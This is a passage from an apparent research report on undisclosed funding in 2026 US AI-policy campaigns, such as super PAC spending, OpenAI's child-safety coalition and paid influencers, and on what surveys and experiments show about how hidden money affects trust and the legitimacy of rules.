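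Organisers of the QuitGPT boycott made the same attempt nationally by asking candidates to pledge to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists a coalition of more than 50 groups. It calls the super PAC a creation of "ChatGPT & Palantir", although the donors it names are individuals: Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Marc Andreessen.

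Leading the Future was easier to campaign against because it disclosed its donors. Activists could put well-known names and companies on a website, which they couldn't do with the unnamed people behind Public First Action. In that sense, disclosure worked as its supporters hope, though through activists and journalists rather than voters reading filings. But it also put the group that disclosed more at a disadvantage, which other groups could reasonably take as a reason not to name their donors in 2028.

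### The retreat after June

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). Much of the general-election money went to candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which works out to about $3 million.

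Late spending did little to change this. PaidForPolitics' totals through November 11 are about $3.6 million higher than The Intercept's two figures combined. Even if all of that difference went to contested races, those races would have received only about a tenth of the total.

Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26 and still reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarised by Bot Mutiny. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI. Some general-election candidates competed to appear more supportive of AI regulation, which suggests that they read public opinion the same way.

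AI groups may have more ordinary reasons for backing safe candidates. In a safe district, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and money should matter more there because party labels don't help voters choose. In a contested general election, helping one candidate antagonizes the other party, which is a problem for groups that want allies in both. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the groups may be trying to gain a few allies who can block regulation.

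Crypto super PACs also wanted allies in both parties, and the public is wary of crypto too, but the PACs still spent tens of millions of dollars on contested general elections. So not every industry would have been as cautious as the AI groups, and fear of a backlash probably explains some of their caution. But the crypto groups had more money, and much of their spending went to one Senate race in Ohio.

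### Why win rates are poor evidence

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs, according to a CNBC analysis republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them had won except Bores. The two networks had similar win rates, but these don't show whether their money decided the races.

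The groups' win records mostly reflect whom they chose to support. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), published ten days after the vote, shows this for crypto. Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92 percent. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. White also finds that most of the combined AI and crypto spending in competitive races supported losers. The AI networks' biggest general-election effort, in South Carolina, also failed.

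The losses don't prove that voters punished the money. Groups spend most on races they expect to be close, which are also the ones they are most likely to lose. The candidates also differed in ways unrelated to AI. Leading the Future's only losing candidate by July was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Think Big spent more than $1 million for Jackson in an Illinois primary and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). His conviction is a simpler explanation for his defeat than either side's ads.

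No race had a control group of similar voters who saw the same campaign without the AI money or without learning who paid for it. A researcher could create one with online ads by picking postcodes at random, showing voters in half of them who was funding an ad and what the funder wanted from Congress, and comparing the results by precinct. Without such a test, even two elections with the same candidate can suggest opposite conclusions about the effect of the money. In 2024, a Fairshake affiliate spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, Brown lost, and Fairshake took the credit. In 2026, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won, but 2026 was a much better year for Democrats.

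## Does hidden funding lower trust, and does the loss reach the rule itself?

Surveys and experiments are better evidence of whether hidden money makes a rule seem less legitimate than election results, which can't settle the question because voters choose candidates and rarely judge how a law was made. Surveys and experiments measure three opinions that hidden money could damage: trust in government, trust in advocacy groups, and the belief that lawmakers made a particular decision properly. Each can change without the others.

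### Why trust in government barely moves with the law

Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy*, report Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's finding that the vast majority of Americans think special interests have too much control and want limits on campaign spending. Almost half supported stopping organised interests from contacting members of Congress.

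Primo, who ran the Florida survey on disclosure, and Jeffrey Milyo concluded in 2020 that stricter campaign finance laws have little effect on trust. If money were a main cause of distrust, these laws should raise trust.

These findings are compatible, partly because few people notice the laws. Suppose a disclosure law raises trust in government by 10 percentage points among people who know about it, but only 5 percent of residents know about it. Trust statewide then rises by half a point. If about a fifth of residents trusted the government before the law, a pollster would need to survey around 100,000 people before it and another 100,000 after it to detect the change reliably.

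People may also call money corrupting because they already distrust politicians. Someone who is angry with Congress about prices or a war will readily agree that donors have bought it, and would still be angry if the donations stopped. Strict laws may not change what people see, since donors can send their money through other channels and run the same ads.

The finding about laws is only weak evidence about secrecy itself, since people who have never heard of a disclosure law can still react to a news story about a secret donor. But experiments on openness also suggest that trust in government is hard to change. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) reviews several in which telling people how officials had reached a decision had no effect on their general political trust. One story about one decision is probably too little to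 change an opinion formed over many years. So the exposure of a single AI campaign would probably change trust in Congress very little, though a long run of exposures might change it more.

### Trust in the group that hid its backer

Trust in a particular group should be easier to change, because most people know little about the group beforehand. A front group can be persuasive while its backer stays hidden. In one experiment, people who used the websites of fake grassroots groups became less certain about the causes of global warming, and about humans' role in it, than people who used the websites of genuine ones.

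Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, studied what happens when people learn that a grassroots movement was faked, a practice called astroturf lobbying. They used a real case from Switzerland's 2013 referendum on banning signing bonuses and severance payments for senior executives. Economiesuisse, the main business federation, spent eight million francs opposing the ban. Shortly before the vote, a student job agency hired by the public relations firm running the federation's campaign offered students work posting comments against the ban under fake names, as "critical citizens". Economiesuisse denied any involvement, and the public relations firm's co-owner and the head of the agency said they had acted on their own account.

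Business students at a German university read either this story or a version rewritten as genuine grassroots lobbying. Those who read about the fake campaign rated the organisation as barely trustworthy and hardly authentic. Those who read the grassroots version rated it higher, but their trust was low too.

The experiment was small. The paper reports 138 participants in its introduction and 82 valid answers in its method section. With about 41 people reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is large for this kind of research. Participants also had to stay on the page with the story for at least three minutes, much longer than most people spend on an article about campaign money. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure can hurt a front group badly, but it provides little evidence of how much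 an ordinary exposure would.

In Lock and Seele's study, participants who thought such campaigns were common trusted the organisation less. The opposite result was also plausible, since people often forgive what everybody does. But the study did not vary this belief at random, so the link may not be causal. Cynical people might both expect more fakery and trust organisations less.

For AI policy, the more important question is whether exposing one front group also lowers trust in honest groups. Lock and Seele argue that it does, because suspicion spreads to real citizens' initiatives, but they didn't ask participants about any other group. The model of cues makes the same prediction. If that prediction is right, a local association worried about a data centre would find it harder to get a hearing because a trade association had used a similar name elsewhere.

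The loss of trust would hurt one side more than the other. Local groups opposed to data centres and volunteer groups that want stricter AI rules depend heavily on looking like ordinary citizens. A company that lobbies under its own name has less of that kind of trust to lose.

### Fair hearings and liked outcomes

Tyler and other legitimacy researchers in psychology and law argue that people accept decisions they dislike if the procedure was fair, for example if officials heard everyone affected. The rival view is that people care mainly about whether a decision suits them. Rasmussen and Reher measured both influences in the same experiment.

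The 2019 survey had about 3,100 participants in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read two invented accounts of a national legislature deciding on a policy, one about tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one about limits on sugar in drinks. The accounts varied at random in whether lawmakers invited business groups and "cause groups" (environmental or consumer organisations) to testify, whether they invited equal numbers of each, which groups got what they wanted, and how much of the public agreed with the decision. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the process was fair and democratic and whether policymakers had considered the views of all relevant actors.

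| Change in the account, or in the participant's own view | Change in the rating of the process |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers invite neither type of group, instead of equal numbers of both | −0.95 |
| They invite more business groups than cause groups, instead of equal numbers | −0.49 |
| They invite more cause groups than business groups, instead of equal numbers | −0.33 |
| The decision suits only business groups, instead of both types | −0.26 |
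| The decision suits only cause groups, instead of both types | −0.10 |
| 70 percent of the public support the decision, instead of opposing it | +0.43 |
| The participant strongly favours the decision, instead of strongly opposing it | +0.65 |

Going from strong opposition to strong support for the decision matters somewhat more than a business-dominated hearing, but few pairs of people differ that much. Each one-point step in liking the decision adds only 0.16, about a third of what such a hearing takes away, so by this measure procedure matters a great deal.

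However, the measure is biased towards finding an effect of procedure. Participants were rating the process, and one of the three statements, about considering all relevant actors, nearly repeats what they had just read about the invitations. Rasmussen and Reher got similar results from each statement separately, which eases this concern. It is striking that liking the decision changed the ratings at all, since a participant's support for a tax cut doesn't make the hearing before it any fairer.

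People rate a decision that 70 percent of the public supports after a business-dominated hearing about as legitimate as one that 70 percent opposes after a balanced hearing. A popular AI rule could therefore seem about as legitimate as an unpopular one made through a clean process, even after some bad news about how the popular rule was made.

None of the accounts mentioned money, but the results suggest how a front group could affect legitimacy. A hearing on an AI bill with five company representatives and five citizens' groups would look balanced. If reporters later found that companies ran three of the citizens' groups, the true balance would be eight to two. Going by the table, people who fully revised their view of the hearing would rate it about half a point lower. Their ratings might fall further because they had been deceived, or less because the hearing's organisers had been deceived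 too.

The penalty was largest when business dominated the hearing and was the only side to get what it wanted. Rasmussen and Reher estimate that penalty at about 0.85 points, compared with a process in which both types of group had an equal hearing and liked the result. When cause groups dominated and only they were satisfied, the drop was about 0.51 points. Giving the under-represented side the outcome it wanted generally did not make up for excluding it, so a bad decision does not explain all of the loss.

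### Why cause groups get more leeway

People tolerate cause groups more than businesses for two reasons that Rasmussen and Reher measured: they think cause groups have less money and represent society better. British and American participants who saw the two types as equally rich and equally representative hardly cared which one dominated a hearing. Those who saw business as much richer or much less representative rated a hearing dominated by business 0.8 to 1.0 points below one dominated by cause groups.

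Hidden funding can protect the belief that a group serves a cause or that it has little money. An industry-backed group with a civic name gets some of the tolerance people give cause groups. A safety-side group that really is a cause group keeps more of that tolerance if people don't know that it has tens of millions of dollars, or that much of its money comes from an AI company or a few rich donors. Exposure could therefore hurt the safety side more than its supporters expect, since part of its advantage depends on looking poorer than its opponents. Rasmussen and Reher did not test this directly. They measured how participants already saw such groups, and learning about a donor might not change that view much.

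A group's own supporters could react more strongly to hidden funding than the general public. *Public opinion towards interest groups* (2024) reports that citizens with ties to cause groups are especially sensitive to how those groups are represented. Members and volunteers are also the people most likely to hear about a funding scandal.

### Does a fair process make people accept the decision?

Perceived legitimacy consists of believing that a hearing was fair and accepting its result. The evidence on acceptance is much weaker than the evidence on fairness.

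Beyers and Arras showed 2,138 Belgians one of five versions of a newspaper article. Each version reported that the European Environment Agency wanted organic packaging for all food, which would reduce pollution but raise costs for companies and possibly prices for shoppers. The versions differed in whom the agency had consulted. Participants rated both the procedure and the decision. The table gives the average procedure ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

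| Whom the agency consulted | Acceptance of the procedure |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 |
| A committee of business groups only | 0.35 |
| A committee of consumer groups only | 0.42 |
| An online consultation open to everyone | 0.44 |
| A committee of business and consumer groups | 0.51 |

These citizens rated consulting only business no better than consulting nobody. They also rated the balanced committee above a consultation open to anyone. Company leaders in food, packaging and hospitality gave the balanced committee their highest rating too, at 0.44 against 0.35 for a business-only committee. Only about 220 of them answered, so that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they wanted the other side kept out.

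Acceptance of the decision, in contrast, was about the same whichever article people read. It averaged about 0.7 among citizens, with or without consultation.

Beyers and Arras still conclude that procedure matters for the decision, because people who rated the procedure highly also tended to accept the decision. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating of the procedure was associated with a 0.51 rise in acceptance. The link was stronger among right-leaning people, who generally liked the packaging rule less. The rise was about 0.69 at the far right of the political scale and about 0.33 at the far left. This seems to fit Tyler's theory that fair procedure makes people more willing to accept decisions that go against them.

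But the experiment casts doubt on that reading. The balanced committee raised acceptance of the procedure by 0.17. If each unit of procedural acceptance produced 0.51 units of acceptance of the decision, the committee should have raised acceptance of the decision by about 0.09. The actual change was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02, so an effect of 0.09 is very unlikely. More likely, people who liked the packaging rule rated the procedure highly for that reason. The right-leaning participants who accepted the procedure may have been the ones who cared about plastic waste.

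In Beyers and Arras's pilot study, the first version of the "nobody" article said nothing about consultation, and many participants complained that they couldn't judge the procedure without that information. Beyers and Arras then rewrote it to say that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part. People who hear nothing about how a decision was made have little basis for thinking it illegitimate. As long as a donor stays hidden and nobody mentions the secrecy, a rule's reputation should suffer no more than if the donor didn't exist.

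### When people can't judge the outcome

Other experiments did find that the way a decision is made affects how willing people are to accept it. Rasmussen and Reher describe laboratory studies by Terwel and colleagues in which students were less willing to accept decisions on storing carbon dioxide if only one of two types of interest group had taken part.

Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked whether secrecy helped explain the huge protests against a planned trade agreement between the European Union and the United States, which occurred even in countries that economists expected to benefit. They described an invented international agreement to a representative German panel, varying only whether it had been negotiated openly or in secret. People were almost 16 percent less likely to approve of the agreement if it had been negotiated in secret. The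 effect also held for an environmental agreement.

Juhl and Hilpert argue that openness lets journalists and elected representatives raise the alarm about bad clauses, so when nobody could watch, people assume that more bad clauses got through. People can reason this way without reading the text, and almost nobody reads it.

This may explain why the Belgian and German results differ. Most people can decide whether they want plastic packaging banned, so they have little need to know who advised the agency. They can't easily judge a long trade agreement, so they use the way it was negotiated as a cue to its quality. Carbon storage is similarly technical. The details of AI rules, such as which models a law covers or what a safety plan must contain, are more like the trade agreement. If this explanation is right, news of secret influence could do more damage to an AI rule than to a simple ban.

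Secret negotiations differ from secret donors, though, because the officials who write a trade agreement also hide the text. But a legislature can hold open hearings and publish every draft of an AI bill while a nonprofit with unnamed donors runs ads for it. Citizens could reasonably blame the nonprofit and not the legislature, and the penalty for the law would then be smaller than the one Juhl and Hilpert found.

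More openness doesn't always help. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues tested its effect with invented accounts of decisions in schools. They found that openness can make people accept a procedure, but they call the common belief in a simple positive link naive. De Fine Licht also ran an experiment with more than 1,000 people, summarised in The Business of Government (2014), in which openness did less for decisions that involved human life or well-being. The suggested reason is that openness reveals "taboo tradeoffs", such as officials weighing lives against money, which people may find offensive.

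AI rules involve tradeoffs of this kind, and a legislator who openly explained how much economic growth was worth giving up to reduce the chance of a deadly accident might lose support. A list of donors reveals a different sort of fact, so these results are only a loose guide to the effects of campaign disclosure. In Beyers and Arras's review, openness about the reasons for a policy worked better than detailed information on how officials had reached it.

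### Trust and support for AI rules

AI surveys usually ask whether people want regulation, and only a few relate the answers to trust. The two below reach different conclusions.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions.

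Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven, but it was not significantly associated with trust in technology firms or in government, or with political ideology. People who saw AI as risky and people who knew more about it were the most supportive.

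The difference in questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, and someone can say yes while trusting everybody involved, just as people who trust their pharmacist still want drug safety laws. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI, which is harder to support if you trust the companies. The two and a half years of rapid AI progress between the studies and the six additional countries could also explain part of the difference.

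Neither result suggests that exposed industry money would turn people against AI regulation in general. In Bullock and colleagues' figures, lower trust in AI companies is associated with more support for restrictions, and lower trust in government with less. A scandal could lower both kinds of trust, and the two effects would partly cancel out. Going by Lundgren and Tallberg's figures, neither loss would matter much. These are all associations between existing opinions, so they can't show what a scandal would change.

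Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps favoring public over private authority and international over national rules. American respondents shared the preference for safety. The rules the safety side wants therefore start with more public goodwill than the lighter rules the industry side wants. If the pattern in Rasmussen and Reher's experiment holds for AI, that goodwill would make people more forgiving of how a strict rule passed, whoever paid for the campaign.

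Lundgren and Tallberg expect rules that match public preferences to win more compliance, but they did not measure whether people would see any particular AI rule as properly made. A person could want strict rules and still resent one that a rival company had secretly paid for.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies also make AI rules, and they must generally invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before issuing it. This process resembles the open consultation in the Belgian experiment, and it creates a public record of who took part.

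Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed that record for 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They started with 13,698 comments and removed the very short ones, most of which came from individuals, along with duplicates and mass mailings. That left 2,664. Businesses were the largest category but wrote only 27 percent (709).

Tran and colleagues used language models to extract every source that the comments cited. Among comments of equal length, those from civil society groups, universities and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The researchers conclude that the comments alone don't support the idea that industry captures regulators by overwhelming them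 with technical information. They note that industry has large advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and their associations provide the legal evidence. Counting only the companies would therefore understate how much evidence industry contributes.

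A larger problem here is that the study sorts commenters by type of organisation, not by who funds them. A front group with a civic name could count as civil society, and so could a think tank that depends on one philanthropist. The study finds that civil society brings more evidence than business, but it does not show how much of that evidence companies or wealthy donors paid for.

Matching commenters with their funders would help but would be hard to do fairly. Researchers could easily find many safety-side groups in Coefficient Giving's grant database. Groups that get money from companies or anonymous donors would often look independent because no database lists the gifts. The side that discloses more would therefore seem to have more captive experts.

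Self-citation is a smaller sign of dependence, and anyone can check it. More than half of the 779 commenters in that analysis cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them produced 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so the habit isn't limited to industry.

### An experiment on hidden money and an AI rule

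None of these experiments varied who secretly paid for a campaign and then measured whether people accepted the resulting AI rule. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods.

In a first survey, participants would give their views on two state laws, one requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and the other stopping cities from adding their own AI rules. Two weeks later, each participant would read a short news article saying that the legislature had passed one of the two. Most would read about the law they liked less, to separate legitimacy from popularity. The article would say that a group called Citizens for Responsible AI had campaigned for the law, and it would come in four versions, assigned at random.

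| What the article says about the group's money | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A hidden donor, as most people experience it |
| The group refuses to name its donors, and nobody else knows who they are | Secrecy that people know about |
| After the vote, reporters noticed that public filings had always listed an AI company as the main donor | An unnoticed donor |
| After the vote, reporters discovered that an AI company was the main donor and that the group had concealed it | An exposed donor |

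The third and fourth versions name the same donor, so the difference between them would measure the effect of concealment. The difference between the first and third would measure the effect of the donor's identity. AI companies fund both sides, so making an AI company the donor in both laws' campaigns is realistic. It would also keep the comparison between the two sides fair.

Half of the articles would also say that the legislature held open hearings where both supporters and opponents testified, and the other half would say that it held none. This would test whether a fair procedure protects a law's perceived legitimacy when its supporters behave badly.

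The main outcome would be agreement, on a five-point scale, that the legislature made the law properly and that companies and citizens who dislike it should still obey it. Other questions would cover trust in the group, in the legislature, and in an unrelated local group that the article doesn't mention, to show whether suspicion spreads. Participants could also choose whether to sign a petition for repeal, since their actions may differ from their survey answers. Researchers would have to tell participants at the end that the law and the group were invented, as Beyers and Arras did.

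The experiment should be large enough to detect a drop of 0.15 points in ratings. A business-dominated hearing lowered ratings by about half a point in Rasmussen and Reher's experiment, and a single secret donor is a weaker sign of unfairness. Judging by the spread of answers in the Belgian experiment, the standard deviation would be about one point. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that size, after correcting for three comparisons, each version needs about 930 opponents of the law, or roughly 3,700 in total. Adding 1,200 supporters for comparison brings the sample to about 5,000, around half the size of Rasmussen and Reher's.

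That sample would be too small for some questions. With about 465 opponents reading each version for each law, the experiment could detect a difference between the two sides' penalties only if it were about a quarter of a point or larger. It would have the same difficulty detecting whether open hearings soften the effect of exposure. Researchers who care most about those questions should drop the second version of the article and divide its readers among the other three.

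The results would also need to be scaled down to apply to a real campaign, because most citizens never hear about the money. Those who do might include most of the legislators, lobbyists and company lawyers who decide whether to challenge the law, so researchers should survey some people in these groups separately.

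## What happened when hidden funding in AI campaigns was exposed or alleged?

On April 1, 2026, the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported that OpenAI was the only funder of a child-safety coalition and that some member groups had joined without knowing this. The coalition is the closest real equivalent to the fictional Citizens for Responsible AI, but its funding was not dark money in the usual sense, because OpenAI's role had been on file with the state for more than two months.

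### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The coalition grew out of a fight over a California bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other tech companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. OpenAI responded in December with a measure that largely repeated existing law, and the one with more "yes" votes would win, as CalMatters reported. California's insurers had tried a similar tactic with Proposition 104 in 1988.

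In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into one ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI's role was public, and Common Sense Media (2026) named the company in the headline of its announcement.

The campaign for the measure concealed OpenAI's role. The fullest summary of the Standard's findings is Zukas (2026), *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, a post on the blog of a company that sells privacy software. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee, the day before the announcement, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. In February, the coalition's emails to child-safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required fine print of an attached flyer. By March the coalition was asking groups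 to endorse general principles instead of a ballot measure, and the fine print was gone. Neither the coalition's home page nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI.

Anyone who looked up the committee could still have found the funder. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form on which companies that pay for campaigns list their owners, gives a committee name that begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". It also lists Microsoft as a part-owner of OpenAI's parent company. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, signed the form on January 22. The funding was therefore on record but unnoticed. But the coalition had left the donor's name out of the pages its audience would read, and some groups reacted as if they had uncovered a secret.

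Some news coverage added to the confusion. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was joining forces with the coalition. Viewers would have thought the coalition already existed and that OpenAI had decided to help it.

The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with fourteen member organisations. Two resigned when they learned who was funding it, and another first heard about the funding from the Standard. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after finding out about the funding, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, looked at the coalition's website and told the Standard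 that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". OpenAI did not reply to a request for comment, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

Only two of the fourteen left, which is a small loss. Some of the other twelve may already have known about OpenAI's involvement, and others may not have minded, since the principles they had endorsed were vague and fairly uncontroversial.

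The exposure also led people to look for a motive. Gizmodo and Zukas pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a leading role at another company, World, that sells a way to verify people's ages. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have required chatbot companies to estimate their users' ages. Neither article has evidence that this was why OpenAI supported the measure. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI, which had just helped defeat a stricter bill, wanted to prevent stricter rules. But people may find the less flattering explanation easier to believe when a company leaves its name off a campaign.

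The sponsors had already put the ballot measure on hold when The Standard published its report. Early in the year, two advocacy groups warned lawmakers that the measure would shield AI companies by covering only "severe harms". One of them also objected that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it later, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Common Sense Media met with opponents in February, and the sponsors paused the measure and turned to the legislature.

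In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote (EPIC, 2026). They pointed to lawsuits from at least seven families over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. These critics already knew OpenAI was behind the measure, and would have objected just as much if every email had named the company.

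The table shows how the proposed rule changed.

| Proposal | Who backed it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot measure, autumn 2025 | Common Sense Media | A ban on student smartphones in schools; no access for minors to chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk |
| Ballot measure, December 2025 | OpenAI | A protocol for users with suicidal thoughts; a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI |
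| Merged ballot measure, January 2026 | Both | Age estimates, independent audits, parental controls, no ads aimed at children, no simulated romance with minors; enforcement by the state attorney general |
| Senate Bill 1119, signed in September 2026 | Legislators, with OpenAI's support | Age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted ads, plus time limits for minors, safety plans, and possible legal liability for companies that fail to act |

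The final law is much stricter than the measure OpenAI first proposed, yet the company urged Newsom to sign it. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, Ann O'Leary (2026), who also signed the January form, described the bill as building on the company's work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act and praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, along with a more controversial law on addictive social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

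Exposure may have weakened OpenAI's position in the legislature between April and August, which could explain the time limits and the liability. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, also co-wrote the new bill and would probably have wanted strict provisions anyway.

Moving the fight to the legislature probably helped the rule's legitimacy more than the exposure hurt it. In January, state senator Steve Padilla had argued that a bill would be better than a ballot measure because hearings would let the public comment. If fair procedure is a separate source of legitimacy, as Levi and colleagues propose, the legislative process gave the law a claim to acceptance that the coalition's emails didn't affect. Californians may not see it that way, and the support of politicians and companies is only weak evidence that they do.

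### Build American AI's influencers

The industry nonprofit Build American AI concealed its role from a much larger audience by paying social media influencers. WIRED revealed the campaign, and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises its report. At first, the influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. Later, marketing agencies offered some creators thousands of dollars per video to warn that China's progress in AI threatened jobs, data privacy and national security. The suggested scripts had them say this while cooking or looking after children. Some creators labelled their posts as ads but didn't always make clear who was paying. Others turned the work down because the focus on China made them uncomfortable.

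Several layers separated the campaign from its original donors. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, an agency called SM4 ran the campaign. Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not name its donors, funded it. Tracing the campaign to the nonprofit therefore revealed the super PAC network the nonprofit belongs to, but not the people who supplied the money.

Paid influencers may also be more misleading than a super PAC with a pleasant name. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a listener believes a speaker who probably shares their interests. A parent watching another parent talk in a kitchen has more reason to assume shared interests than someone who sees "American Mission" at the end of an ad. The academic critic whom WIRED quoted made a similar argument. But the reporting doesn't measure what viewers believed before or after they learned who had paid, so it doesn't test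 this argument.

A week before WIRED's report, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. One target was PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that the articles appeared on a site called Acutus under the names of reporters who didn't exist, including a "Michael Chen". More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, according to the investigation, including some that favoured the drug industry, cryptocurrency and several Republican Senate campaigns. If so, the site probably had many clients.

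Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the site or used it, and that an outside vendor seemed to have used it. The Swiss business federation Economiesuisse gave much the same answer about its fake commenters in 2013. Both replies could be true, but they are hard to check because a chain of contractors separates a funder from the work it funds, just as a chain of nonprofits separates a donor from an ad.

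In November 2026, the Midas Project's news site, Model Republic, published a larger investigation. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had likely been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Only one post both carried an ad label and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit backed by David Sacks. Some of the articles defended selling advanced chips to China, which seems at odds with Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI and suggests that different clients paid for different campaigns.

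The word "likely" matters because most of the posts contain no sign of sponsorship. The investigation is still useful evidence on the effects of exposure. Model Republic thinks an influencer marketing company called Urban Legend organised the campaigns. WIRED had already reported on similar work by the company, and that publicity evidently hadn't put it out of business.

It is also unclear whether the exposure cost the industry network any money. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter. But its donations had already stopped after March, and the public's hostility to its message is a more obvious reason for donors to hold back. The influencers mostly promoted a general attitude towards AI and China, so no particular bill's fate could show whether the exposure mattered.

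### Money the safety side had already published

Several well-known exposures of the AI safety side concerned funding that was already disclosed. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had listed its grants to Horizon in its public database, but most readers were only then learning that a funder worried about AI catastrophes was paying people who advised lawmakers on AI. Critics argued that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon replied that its funders do not choose the fellows or where they work.

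The fellowship continued, and over the next two years Congress did not pass the licensing rules for advanced AI that some groups in the same network wanted. The story's most lasting effect was probably to give opponents of AI regulation an argument. In 2025, Sacks alleged that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning the public against AI. According to Fortune (2025), the "propaganda money" he meant came largely from effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members focus on preventing catastrophes.

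Listing a funder in a database doesn't inform the people affected. A constituent who meets a congressional aide has no reason to search for the aide's name in a foundation's records, and a child-safety group has no reason to look up a committee's registered name. The OpenAI and Horizon cases differ in what the audience was told. OpenAI's coalition described the measure's sponsors to child-safety groups but left out the company. Horizon's funder was on the record for anyone who asked, though most people never thought to ask. The cases would be alike if a fellow had named other funders to a legislator and omitted Open Philanthropy.

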